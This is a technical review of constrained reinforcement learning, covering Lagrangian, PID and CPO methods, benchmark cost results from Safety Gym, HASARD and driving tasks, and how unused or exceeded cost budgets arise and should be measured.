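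Small budgets also slow recovery. Costs cannot be negative, so λ can fall by at most ηd per round, but it can rise much faster. If the budget is 25 and the agent is unsafe on all 1,000 steps of an episode, λ rises by 975η in one round. Reversing that increase takes 39 rounds in which the agent incurs no cost. During those rounds, the agent may be far more cautious than the limit requires.

Waiting longer between multiplier updates also seems to hurt. When Chemingui and colleagues made 100 policy updates per multiplier update instead of 10, the average cost in a simulated drone task rose from 0.23 to 4.87 times the limit. The standard deviation over three runs was 7.77, so one bad run may account for most of the increase.

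### PID Lagrangian methods

Stooke and colleagues replaced the running total with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool for keeping machines at a set point:

λ = [K_P(Ĵ_C − d) + K_I I + K_D D]₊

The three K's are adjustable weights on the terms. I is the running total of violations, kept at or above zero, and D is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as a violation appears and removes it as soon as the violation ends. In the spring equation, this term acts as friction. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still under the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

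The proportional and derivative terms change how the cost reaches the limit d, but not the value at which it settles. Once the cost is steady at d, both terms are zero, and the running total alone keeps λ at the required value. A well-tuned PID controller therefore leaves no more safety margin than the standard method.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments under the standard update. Increasing the integral strength reduced the oscillations, but at high values the multiplier fluctuated wildly and the agent earned less reward. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept reward high over a wide range of integral strengths. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in their example.

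Other researchers have found less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference in performance between PID and the standard multiplier update, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID strengths are sensitive and rarely transfer well between tasks. Their method keeps a running estimate of disturbances, such as noise and shifts in the policy, and cancels their effect on the cost. It also replaces the fixed target with one that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations during training. Because the target still ends at d, the policy is still trained to spend the whole budget.

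*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) instead addresses the delay in the policy update by adding an extra penalty that grows with the size of the violation. The penalty is weaker where cost is more sensitive to the policy's parameters, because an update there could overshoot. Since the extra penalty is zero for every policy within the limit, the problem keeps the same KKT solutions, including those whose cost equals the limit.

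### An all-or-nothing multiplier

In the four-round example, the policy jumps when λ crosses 0.05. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses the reverse jump, in which the multiplier responds to a fixed policy. The multiplier is chosen to minimise the penalised objective. The best λ is 0 if the policy is under the limit, but if the policy is over it, a larger λ always lowers the objective further. If λ has a maximum, the best λ therefore jumps from 0 to that maximum as the policy's cost, c, crosses the limit, d.

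This all-or-nothing response occurs even if the cost estimate is exact. The standard update softens the response by taking small steps, but each step still moves the multiplier towards one extreme or the other. Entropy regularisation doesn't remove the response either, because it smooths how the policy responds to λ, not how the multiplier responds to a fixed policy.

A simple way to smooth the multiplier's response is to add λ²/(2β) to the quantity that λ minimises, where β is a positive constant. The best multiplier is then β(c − d) if the cost is over the limit, and zero otherwise. Yu and colleagues object that this penalty starts only after a violation. The method also leaves a permanent violation, because λ can stay positive only while c is above d. If β is 0.02, holding the robot's multiplier at 0.05 requires a cost of 27.5.

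Structural Dual Adaptation, the method Yu and colleagues propose, can start penalising earlier. Between zero and its maximum, the multiplier satisfies:

λ = β(c + m − d)

Here m is a second average of the episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high reward after subtracting the charge for cost. Because m depends on λ, the program finds λ by a short numerical search. If all episodes cost the same, m equals c and the penalty starts at half the budget.

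With this rule, the cost need not settle at d. Suppose the robot has a budget of 25, uses β = 0.004 and takes Middle every time. Then c and m are both 20, and λ is 0.004 × 15 = 0.06. With that multiplier, Middle is the best route, so training can settle there with 5 units of the budget unused. For training to settle at a cost of 25, β would have to be 0.002. Yu and colleagues give the general formula for that value, but using it requires knowing the correct multiplier in advance, so in practice choosing β also sets a safety margin of unknown size.

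Yu and colleagues tested their method with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on tasks with a cost limit of 25. In a simulated four-legged walking task, the share of training updates over the limit fell from 38.7 per cent with the standard multiplier to 6.7 per cent with theirs. In a two-legged task, it fell from 41.7 to 13.0 per cent. In both tasks, their multiplier's average change per update was about ten times larger than the standard multiplier's.

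Starting the penalty earlier explains only part of this improvement. A variant with a fixed offset was also set to start penalising at half the budget when all episodes had the same cost, but it still exceeded the limit in 24.8 per cent of updates on the four-legged task.

### Capping the multiplier

Many programs cap λ so that a long run of violations can't drive it so high that it takes a long time to come down. But λ can then settle at the cap while the cost is still above d. If the robot's cap is 0.04, Fast remains the best route and the cost stays at 40, however long training continues. The cap has to be at least as high as the multiplier the problem requires. For the robot, the ceiling from Slater's condition guarantees that 0.13 is enough.

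Chemingui and colleagues tested caps of 2, 5 and 10 in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The table gives results for three tasks, with reward on a normalised scale and cost as a multiple of the limit:

| Task | Cap 2 | Cap 5 | Cap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone following a circle | reward 0.79, cost 13.32 | reward 0.49, cost 0.23 | reward 0.37, cost 0.00 |
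| Car following a circle | reward 0.75, cost 8.07 | reward 0.66, cost 0.11 | reward 0.57, cost 0.00 |
| Four-legged robot following a circle | reward 0.58, cost 0.25 | reward 0.48, cost 0.00 | reward 0.41, cost 0.04 |

A cap of 2 on λ was far too low for the drone and the car but enough for the four-legged robot, where higher caps only reduced the reward. These results contradict a remark in the paper's theory section that restricting λ to any bounded range leaves the problem equivalent. The argument for that remark replaces a positive optimal multiplier with 1, which preserves complementary slackness but not stationarity.

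Reward probably falls at high caps because of how this algorithm chooses λ. It samples from five fixed values between zero and the cap, so a higher cap spreads those values out and makes the larger ones penalize cost more heavily. Under the standard update, a cap that λ never reaches has no effect. When the values of λ are far apart, there may also be none that brings the cost close to the limit. In the drone task, Chemingui and colleagues trained a separate agent at each of five fixed multipliers, and the cost fell from 2.47 times the limit at the third multiplier to zero at the fourth.

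### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, enforces the limit without a multiplier that builds up over time. At each update, it looks for a new policy near the current one, π_k, by solving a small constrained problem:

maximise the estimated gain in reward

subject to J_C(π_k) + the estimated change in cost ≤ d

and an average difference from π_k of at most δ

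The last condition defines a trust region, a set of policies similar enough to the current one for the estimates to be reasonably accurate. It measures the difference between policies by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their action probabilities. CPO can then estimate a new policy's effect from episodes collected with the current one, by giving more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. As *TRC* (2023) describes, CPO solves the problem approximately by treating reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic.

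CPO also stops where the estimated cost equals the limit, since unused budget allows a step towards higher reward. Suppose the robot takes Fast in 10 per cent of episodes and Middle in the rest, at a cost of 22. Each update raises the share of Fast as far as the trust region and the limit allow. When the share reaches 25 per cent, the cost reaches the limit of 25, and no permitted step increases the reward. The robot then has a single policy with a cost of 25, which dual descent never produced. But if the estimated cost were 3 too low, CPO would stop at a true cost of 28, and so would any multiplier update that settles where the estimated cost equals d.

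Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, meaning how much more its next action is expected to cost than the old policy's would. For typical values the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. CPO's behaviour near the limit therefore depends mainly on how accurate its local estimates are.

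Achiam's 2021 thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brings together this line of work. Achiam recounts that the Safety Gym experiments showed the limits of CPO and led Achiam and colleagues back to the simpler multiplier update, and then to PID control.

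## Reading the costs that trained agents report

If an agent trained without a limit exceeds the cost budget d, theory predicts that the best constrained agent has a cost of exactly d. Deep agents come close to d in some benchmarks and end up far from it in others. The reported cost also depends on when researchers measured it, how many runs they used, and whether the agent was still choosing actions at random.

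### Safety Gym, 2019

Ray and colleagues tested constrained agents in 18 Safety Gym environments, each combining one of three simulated robots, one of three tasks and one of two hazard densities. The cost limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Every result is an average over three training runs that differ only in their random seeds. They compared CPO with two algorithms that use the standard multiplier update, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian builds on Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO.

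Costs differ greatly between environments, so the study divided each agent's excess over the limit by the excess of PPO trained without a constraint:

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of unconstrained PPO − 25)

An agent scores 0 if it stays within the limit and 1 if it exceeds the limit by as much as unconstrained PPO does. Reward is also relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Agent | Normalised reward | Normalised violation |
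|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

In an environment where unconstrained PPO incurs a cost of 125, a score of 0.026 would mean a cost of 27.6, and a score of 0.593 would mean a cost of 84.3.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors, and infer that these environments are harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO. This is plausible, because CPO keeps no running total of past violations that would correct a persistent error. However, they also left out a learned failure predictor used in the original CPO experiments, and they warn that their hand-tuned settings may not show any algorithm at its best. CPO's score also varied widely around its average, from about 0.36 on the two simpler robots to 1.065 on the four-legged one, where it exceeded the limit by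 more than unconstrained PPO did and earned about half as much reward.

These scores are a poor measure of whether agents used the whole budget, because they count only cost above the limit. An agent with a cost of 25, which is the limit, and an agent with a cost of 5 both score 0. Two runs with costs of 20 and 30 have a positive average violation, even though their mean cost is exactly at the limit. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation of only 0.021, but its normalised reward was 0.0. It stayed close to the limit or under it without learning the task.

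### HASARD, 2025

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, reports the actual costs, which makes the prediction easier to check. Its agents see only the game's first-person image and train on six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In Volcanic Venture, for example, the agent collects items and incurs a cost for standing on lava. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls. The budget is 50 for three of the tasks and 5 for the other three. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and each reported cost is the average of the last ten data points of five seeds.

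The table gives the costs at levels 1, 2 and 3. PPOLag is PPO with the standard multiplier update, and PPOPID is PPO with a PID controller.

| Task | Budget | PPO, no constraint | PPOLag | PPOPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 109 / 100 / 118 | 52.41 / 53.50 / 31.89 | 49.79 / 50.30 / 33.89 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 173 / 186 / 348 | 52.00 / 53.10 / 52.54 | 50.53 / 50.38 / 49.02 |
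| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 476 / 608 / 894 | 44.96 / 52.39 / 34.98 | 43.91 / 50.77 / 49.57 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 52 / 62 / 68 | 5.25 / 5.72 / 9.74 | 4.90 / 5.15 / 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41 / 61 / 84 | 5.61 / 5.61 / 5.29 | 5.03 / 5.12 / 4.97 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 14 / 20 / 24 | 5.62 / 5.34 / 5.26 | 5.25 / 4.92 / 4.87 |

Unconstrained PPO exceeds the budget in all 18 settings, so the limit should bind in every one. PPOPID's cost is within 5 per cent of the budget in 16 of them. The exceptions are Precipice Plunge at level 1 and Armament Burden at level 3, where the agent leaves a third of its budget unused.

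Tomilin and colleagues write that PPOPID consistently meets the constraints, but its cost is slightly above the limit d in nine settings and below it in the other nine. An agent whose true cost is exactly d should produce this pattern, because noise pushes its measured cost above d about half the time. Such an agent would therefore fail a strict test at d about as often as it passes.

PPOLag exceeds the budget in 15 of the 18 settings, usually by 4 to 14 per cent, and by 95 per cent in Remedy Rush at level 3. Noise alone would not put so many results over the budget. One possible reason is that λ was still rising late in training, since λ rises only while the average cost is above d.

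Results from PPOCost, a baseline with a fixed penalty, suggest that the multiplier, not the task design, brings costs close to the budget. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward at a rate of 1. Its costs at the three levels are 24.04, 8.19 and 1.35 in Collateral Damage, against a budget of 5, and 6.75, 0.03 and 0.02 in Remedy Rush.

An agent's cost can be near the limit even if incurring it earned no extra reward. In Precipice Plunge at level 1, PPOPID earns 231.53 at a cost of 43.91, while PPOCost earns 237.72 at a cost of 0.69. Unconstrained PPO earns only 243.42, because a winding staircase lets a careful agent reach the bottom unharmed. PPOPID therefore took damage that the task hardly rewards. Once its cost was below the limit of 50, λ could fall towards zero, leaving little pressure to reduce the cost further.

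The base algorithm also matters. With TRPO in place of PPO, the cost in Precipice Plunge at level 1 was 309 with the standard multiplier update and 299 with the PID controller, both about six times the budget. According to the accompanying text, the TRPO versions meet the threshold. That contradicts the table, which is safer to rely on.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag at level 1 with one higher and one lower budget for each task. Its cost followed the budget each time, and tighter budgets gave lower rewards. In some tasks, the reward changed out of proportion to the budget, which is consistent with the theory because the trade-off curve is concave.

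### Limits of zero and below

Agents whose average cost settles at a small positive limit do not necessarily reach zero cost when the limit is zero. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. The average cost fell to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but with a limit of 0, both agents still had some cost after training had converged.

An average cost limit of zero is harder to meet than a limit of 0.5, partly because costs can't be negative. He et al. observe that the cost oscillates around the limit. Low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones when the limit is 0.5, but nothing can offset a violation when the limit is zero, so a single unsafe step in any episode makes the average positive.

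He and colleagues then tried negative limits, which no policy can satisfy. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of 0. They explain that under a negative limit, each CPO update works only to reduce the constraint cost, while PPO-Lagrangian applies roughly the same penalty as before. This is consistent with the multiplier update, where lowering the limit from 0 to −0.1 adds only 0.1η to λ per round. A team that lowers the limit to gain a safety margin should check that this changes its algorithm's behavior.

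They attribute the remaining violations to the design of the cost signal. The standard signal is 0 until the robot enters a hazard and 1 while it stays there, so the agent gets no warning as it approaches. They replaced it with a cost for every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly, but its reward dropped.

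Next, they automated the search for a better signal. They trained agents with 50 candidate cost functions, each a neural network with 41 parameters, then kept the best tenth, varied them at random and repeated. When they added the resulting function to the original cost, trained agents had no violations in any tested environment and earned rewards comparable to those of the baselines.

This is good evidence that the signal matters at a limit of zero, where an optimal agent would have no violations under the original signal either. It is weaker evidence about positive limits, because adding a cost that is never negative also makes the constraint stricter. An agent that spends a budget of 25 on the two costs together has less than 25 left for the original one.

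HASARD's zero-budget results show how much reward such a limit can take away. In these tasks, a violation ended the episode or carried a severe penalty. PPOLag's average cost was still positive in five of the six tasks, and its reward was close to zero in all but Precipice Plunge. Tomilin and colleagues attribute the low rewards to the harsh penalty for exploring, which made the agents overly cautious.

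### Velocity and driving tasks, 2026

In more recent results, some agents finish far above their limit. Yu and colleagues ran the standard multiplier update on five simulated robots, each with a cost limit of 25 for moving too fast. They combined the update with PPO and with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation over five seeds.

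| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 22.46 ± 4.82 | 42.45 ± 7.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 18.72 ± 2.87 | 43.65 ± 1.31 |
| Hopper | 13.96 ± 19.33 | 20.23 ± 28.47 |
| Swimmer | 28.02 ± 4.09 | 22.70 ± 32.10 |
| Walker2d | 13.49 ± 14.55 | 30.67 ± 32.30 |

On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit by 75 per cent with little variation across seeds, so the excess is not bad luck. The multiplier still removed most of the cost, since unconstrained SAC has a cost of 982 on this robot.

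Driving agents also exceed their cost limits. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, mainly tested whether an image-recognition model could warn agents of collisions, but they also report results for many ordinary constrained agents. In their FormulaOne task, a car follows a walled track with 200 barriers, and the cost limit is again 25. On the track with the most barriers near its checkpoints, CPO ended training at a cost of 36.1 and PPO-Lagrangian at 55.8, over three seeds each. Three other constrained algorithms averaged 27.6, 33.0 and 58.7 on the same track. On an easier track, all nine runs of those three algorithms exceeded the limit.

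PPO-Lagrangian did worse than CPO here, the reverse of the Safety Gym result, and short training is a likely reason. Safety Gym's simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or about 330 batches of experience. The driving agents trained for 1 million steps in 50 epochs, with one update of the multiplier λ per epoch. These updates used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. In two other driving runs, first-epoch violations of 45 and 150 both raised λ from 0.001 to 0.036. Because λ changes by at most 0.046 per epoch, it can gain no more than about 2.3 in 50 epochs, however large the violations are.

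A small test with different limits supports this reading. Agents whose reward included a bonus from the image model had average costs of 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5 over the last ten epochs, under limits of 15, 25 and 35. The cost rose by only 4 when the limit rose by 20, but it should have risen by about as much as the limit if λ had had time to adjust. The limits of 15 and 35 had only one run each, so the exact figures mean little.

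A plot of λ during training helps to explain a cost above the limit:

- If λ is still rising at the end, training stopped too early.
- If λ is flat at its cap, the cap is too low.
- If λ is positive and flat below its cap, the cost estimate that drives it must equal d on average, so it differs from the reported cost.

The last case calls for a check on the cost estimate itself.

None of the driving agents that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated completed even one of the track's seven stages, and the agents with the lowest costs were mostly those that moved least. So a cost of 20 here does not mean that the agent drives well within its limit.

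### The same agents measured in different ways

Two tables can give different costs for the same trained agents. The table below shows mean costs from the FormulaOne track, where the cost limit is 25. The test column comes from 50 episodes per run, all run after training.

| Agent | Runs | Final epoch | Last ten epochs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 20.9 | 41.4 | 10.7 |
| PPO with PID | 3 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 23.2 |
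| PPO-Lagrangian with image bonus | 3 | 40.2 | 43.7 | 39.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with calibrated image bonus | 5 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 22.1 |

The first agent's cost appears to be slightly under budget in the final epoch, far over budget across the last ten epochs, and below half of the budget in the test. The final-epoch figure is already an average over the last 100 episodes, or about five epochs, so even that much averaging was not enough to make it reliable. When the cost swings during training, a single epoch can fall at any point in the swing, while a longer average includes the costs of earlier policies.

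Settings that may be missing from a table can matter even more. The PPO-Lagrangian agents in the first row had a test cost of 10.7, while those that ended training at 55.8 had a test cost of 108.6 on the same track. The second group made 10 passes over each batch of data instead of 40, and also had different seeds and a slightly different starting multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming point out that their own method looks worse than one of these PPO-Lagrangian baselines and better than the other.

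Individual runs can be unstable even when their averages agree. In the last row of the table, the two training averages differ by only 0.1, and four of the five runs are within the limit on each measure, but the run that exceeds it is different. One run cost 36.4 in the final epoch and 22.4 over the last ten, while another cost 21.7 and 32.6. When the team repeated all five runs with the same seeds and settings, three were within the limit in the final epoch, and all five were within it over the last ten.

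A reported standard deviation can show that some runs exceeded the limit even when the mean is below it. If every run costs between 0 and the limit d, and the mean is m, the standard deviation can't be larger than √(m(d − m)). On Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian's mean is 13.96 and the limit is 25, so the largest possible value is 12.4, or 13.9 with the usual correction for five seeds. The reported value is 19.33, so at least one run must have cost more than 25.

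Testing usually changes the policy as well. During training, agents sample their actions from a distribution to keep exploring, but in tests researchers often make them take the most likely action every time. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 35. Its best policy takes Fast in 75 per cent of episodes and Middle in the rest, at a cost of exactly 35. A test that always picks the most likely route would make it take Fast every time, at a cost of 40. With a budget of 25, the same test would make it take Middle every time, at a cost of 20. Removing the randomness can therefore create a violation or hide one, so an auditor should test the agent in the form that will be deployed.

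This effect may partly explain why training and test costs differed in another driving task, where a car must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. After 2 million training steps, agents with the image bonus had a training cost of 25.6, and ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agents had one of 43.0. In tests of 200 episodes per run, the costs were 32.3 and 34.2, respectively. The difference between the two groups fell from 17.4 to 1.9, and the agents with the image bonus, which had seemed to be at the limit during training, were well above it.

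A bounded multiplier gives a guarantee about the average training cost, but this guarantee has the same limitation. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove a version of it for their method in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, and add that it does not show that any single policy or episode is within the budget.

### Costly episodes behind an acceptable mean

Individual episodes can cost much more or less than the mean, even when the mean is known precisely. The delivery robot's best policy under a budget of 25 has a mean cost of exactly 25, but one episode in four costs 40, and none costs 25.

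A limit on the mean cost also limits how often costly episodes can occur. Since costs can't be negative, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more if the mean is 25. In general, at most one episode in k can cost k times the budget or more. This is a weak guarantee for a system in which a single very costly episode could be a serious accident.

The FormulaOne agents with a PID controller had a mean test cost of 23.2, which is within the limit, but 15.3 per cent of their episodes had costs above 25, and 8.7 per cent had costs above 100. In the goal-reaching task, about four in five of PPO-Lagrangian's episodes were within the limit, but the others had costs high enough to bring the mean to 36.1.

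Conversely, an auditor who knows only how often episodes exceed certain costs can calculate the lowest possible mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming tested PPO-Lagrangian in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in three settings with progressively larger maps and denser traffic, using a cost limit of 25. The last column gives this minimum, with every episode over 100 counted as 100, every other episode over 25 as 25, and the rest as zero.

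| Setting | Runs | Episodes over 25 | Episodes over 100 | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 18.0% | 14.0% | 15.0 |
| Medium | 5 | 32.8% | 26.0% | 27.7 |
| Hard | 10 | 39.2% | 31.6% | 33.5 |

In the Medium and Hard settings, the agents must have exceeded the limit on average, even though most of their episodes were within it.

Rare, high-cost episodes also make the mean harder to measure. For the robot's best policy, the standard deviation of an episode's cost is 8.7, so an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of 1.2. A policy that costs 250 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest has the same mean of 25, but its standard error over 50 episodes is 10.6, so a measured mean of 15 or 35 would be unremarkable.

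### Constraints on the tail

A designer who cares about the worst episodes can constrain them directly, and Ray and colleagues mention two ways. A chance constraint limits how often the cost may exceed a threshold. A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst quarter or the worst 5 per cent.

Suppose the robot's worst quarter of episodes may cost no more than 25 on average. The policy that takes Fast a quarter of the time now breaks the limit, because its worst quarter consists entirely of Fast and averages 40. Let f be the share of episodes in which the robot takes Fast, with Middle for the rest. If f is below 1/4, the average cost of the worst quarter is:

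[40f + 20(1/4 − f)] / (1/4) = 20 + 80f

This equals 25 when f is 1/16. The best policy therefore takes Fast in one episode out of 16 and Middle in the others:

| Constraint | Share of Fast | Reward | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean at most 25 | 1/4 | 9.25 | 25 | 40 |
| Worst quarter at most 25 | 1/16 | 9.06 | 21.25 | 25 |

The robot still spends the whole budget, but the binding limit is now on the worst quarter of episodes. The mean cost is 3.75 below the budget, and the robot cannot use that slack without breaking the tail limit. If the constraint covers only the worst 5 per cent of episodes, the share of Fast falls to 1/80 and the mean cost to 20.25.

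Under a CVaR constraint, an agent with a mean cost of 21.25 and a limit of 25 has no safety margin, although an auditor might mistake the difference for one. An error in estimating the cost of the worst episodes becomes a violation, just as an error in the mean does under an ordinary limit. That cost is also harder to estimate than the mean, because a test of 50 episodes contains only two or three from the worst 5 per cent.

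The threshold matters as much as the type of constraint. If the worst quarter could cost up to 40 on average, the tail limit would never affect this robot, since no route costs more than 40. If the designer also kept the limit of 25 on the mean, the mean limit would bind again.

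## When the cost stays below the limit

An agent can finish training with part of its cost budget unused for two reasons. Sometimes the optimal policy itself stays below the limit because a higher cost would earn no more reward. In other cases, the optimal policy would use the whole budget, but the training method doesn't reach that policy, so the agent earns less reward than it could. The reported cost can be the same in both cases.

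### Optimal policies that leave budget unused

In the simplest case, the optimal unconstrained policy already fits the budget, as when the delivery robot takes Fast every time under a budget of 45. A team can sometimes establish this without training anything. Xiao and colleagues point out that if even the highest-cost policy is within the budget, the limit has no effect and the multiplier is zero. For example, if each step costs at most 1 and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, no policy can exceed a limit of 1,000.

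Their highest-cost policy takes the action with the highest immediate cost in every state, which may not produce the highest total cost. A car that always takes the most costly action might crash at once and end the episode at a cost of 10, while a car that scrapes along the wall accumulates a cost of 200. The test is valid only for the policy with the highest total cost.

The cost can also stay below its limit when another limit binds first. In the earlier example where Fast uses 100 units of battery, the battery allowance of 10 keeps the pedestrian cost at 22, below its budget of 25. The multiplier for pedestrian cost is zero, and raising that budget to 30 would change nothing. The multiplier for battery use is 0.01, because one more unit lets the robot take Fast in another 1 per cent of episodes.

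Relaxing one limit can use up the slack under another. The extra unit of battery also raises the pedestrian cost by 0.2. If the team raised the battery allowance to 25, the pedestrian cost would reach its own limit of 25, and raising the allowance further would add no reward.

Finally, cost and reward may not conflict near the optimum. In Precipice Plunge, Tomilin and colleagues made the reward proportional to the depth the agent descends, and at level 1 it can descend a staircase unharmed. The fixed-penalty agent earned a reward of 237.72 at almost no cost, and the agent trained with the method of Yu and colleagues earned only slightly more, 243.30, at a cost of 43.09. Because extra cost adds so little reward here, a near-optimal policy could incur almost any cost between 0 and the limit of 50.

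### Policies that cannot randomise

Some teams rule out randomised policies because they want behaviour they can reproduce and explain. The robot must then take the same route in every episode. Under a budget of 25, its best choice is Middle, which earns 9 and leaves 5 of the budget unused. But the multiplier is still 0.05, so multiplying it by the slack of 5 gives 0.25, while complementary slackness requires the product to be zero.

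Solving the dual problem gives the multiplier λ that makes the highest penalised objective as low as possible. As in dual descent, this is λ = 0.05, where Middle and Fast both score 9.25. A robot that can randomise earns 9.25, while one restricted to a single route earns 9. The difference of 0.25 is called the duality gap.

The gap exists because the problem is no longer convex, so a mixture of two available options may not itself be available. On a graph of reward against cost, randomised policies fill the triangle between the three routes, while deterministic policies occupy only its corners. The dual problem gives the same answer for both because a penalised objective always reaches its highest value at a corner.

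Complementary slackness depends on the gap being zero. If π is the best permitted policy, then:

J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π) + λ(d − J_C(π)) ≤ dual value

When the dual value equals J_R(π), all three quantities are equal, so multiplier times slack must be zero. Otherwise, multiplier times slack can be as large as the gap. The size of the gap depends on where the budget falls between the costs of the routes:

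| Budget | Best single route | Slack | Reward | Reward with randomising | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Slow | 10 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | Middle | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 25 | Middle | 5 | 9 | 9.25 | 0.25 |
| 35 | Middle | 15 | 9 | 9.75 | 0.75 |
| 40 | Fast | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For randomised policies, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that there is no gap when some policy is strictly under the limit. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends this to deterministic policies in continuous spaces, under a condition called non-atomicity, which roughly means that no single state has a positive probability of occurring. A deterministic agent can then use random variation in its surroundings instead of flipping a coin. For example, if the robot reads the air temperature before each trip,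 it can take Fast on the warmest quarter of days and Middle on the others. It always does the same thing at the same temperature, but its average cost is 25, assuming that the temperature doesn't affect the costs.

The gap is also likely to be small in a large task with separate states. With one limit, some optimal policy randomises between two actions in only one state. If the policy instead always takes whichever of the two gives the lower total cost, it becomes deterministic and stays within the budget. The amount it leaves unspent is at most the difference in total cost between those two actions. The robot has only one state, so its gap can be large.

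Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one limit, as McMahan (2025) explains in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With two limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. The best deterministic policy can leave part of the budget unspent, just as the best selection of items that can't be cut often leaves some space in a bag. McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one, but its cost may exceed the budget by a small amount chosen in advance. A team that can't accept any excess would have to give the algorithm a lower budget, which may leave more of the original budget unspent.

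Randomising at each step does not always close the gap. In robust constrained problems, a policy must meet the limit under several possible transition rules. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap. This is probably because each rule changes how often the agent visits each state, so a memoryless policy can match a mixture of two policies under one rule but not under all of them. The paper cites an earlier proof that the gap disappears if the agent instead draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round.

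### Slack that comes from the training method

A log-barrier method leaves slack on purpose. It has no separate multiplier, and maximises:

J_R(π) + b log(d − J_C(π))

The positive number b sets the strength of the barrier. The logarithm goes to negative infinity as the slack approaches zero, so the policy never reaches the limit. One more unit of cost lowers the barrier term by about b divided by the slack, so this ratio acts as the multiplier. At the best policy, the multiplier times the slack therefore equals b, not zero.

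With b = 0.1 and a budget of 25, the robot takes Fast in 15 per cent of episodes and Middle in the rest. Its average cost is 23 and its average reward is 9.15, which is 0.1 below the optimum. The slack is b/λ, so a barrier leaves more of the budget unused when extra budget would add less reward.

The benefit is safety during training. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a barrier to keep the policy within the limit as it converges. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the policy must also keep some distance from the limit, because at the boundary the gradient becomes infinite and no step is safe, so training would stop before it converged. Lowering b reduces the slack, but the policy then has to train closer to this boundary.

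Methods with a multiplier leave slack when the multiplier is too high. At λ = 0.06, the robot always takes Middle and leaves 5 of the budget unused. Yu and colleagues prove a local version of this, assuming that reward and cost vary smoothly with the policy's parameters. They calculate how much reward the agent gains per unit of cost when the parameters move in the direction that raises cost fastest. If λ is above that rate, a small enough update lowers the cost, even when the policy is already within the limit.

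The standard update eventually corrects an excessive multiplier, but this can take a long time. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average multiplier on the training tasks peaked at between 25 and 46 per cent of its cap. In most tasks it peaked within three episodes, then declined slowly. But faster updates are risky. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that raising the multiplier's learning rate could degrade performance dramatically, and recommends keeping it far below the policy's. A lower rate reduces swings, but an excessive multiplier then takes longer to come down.

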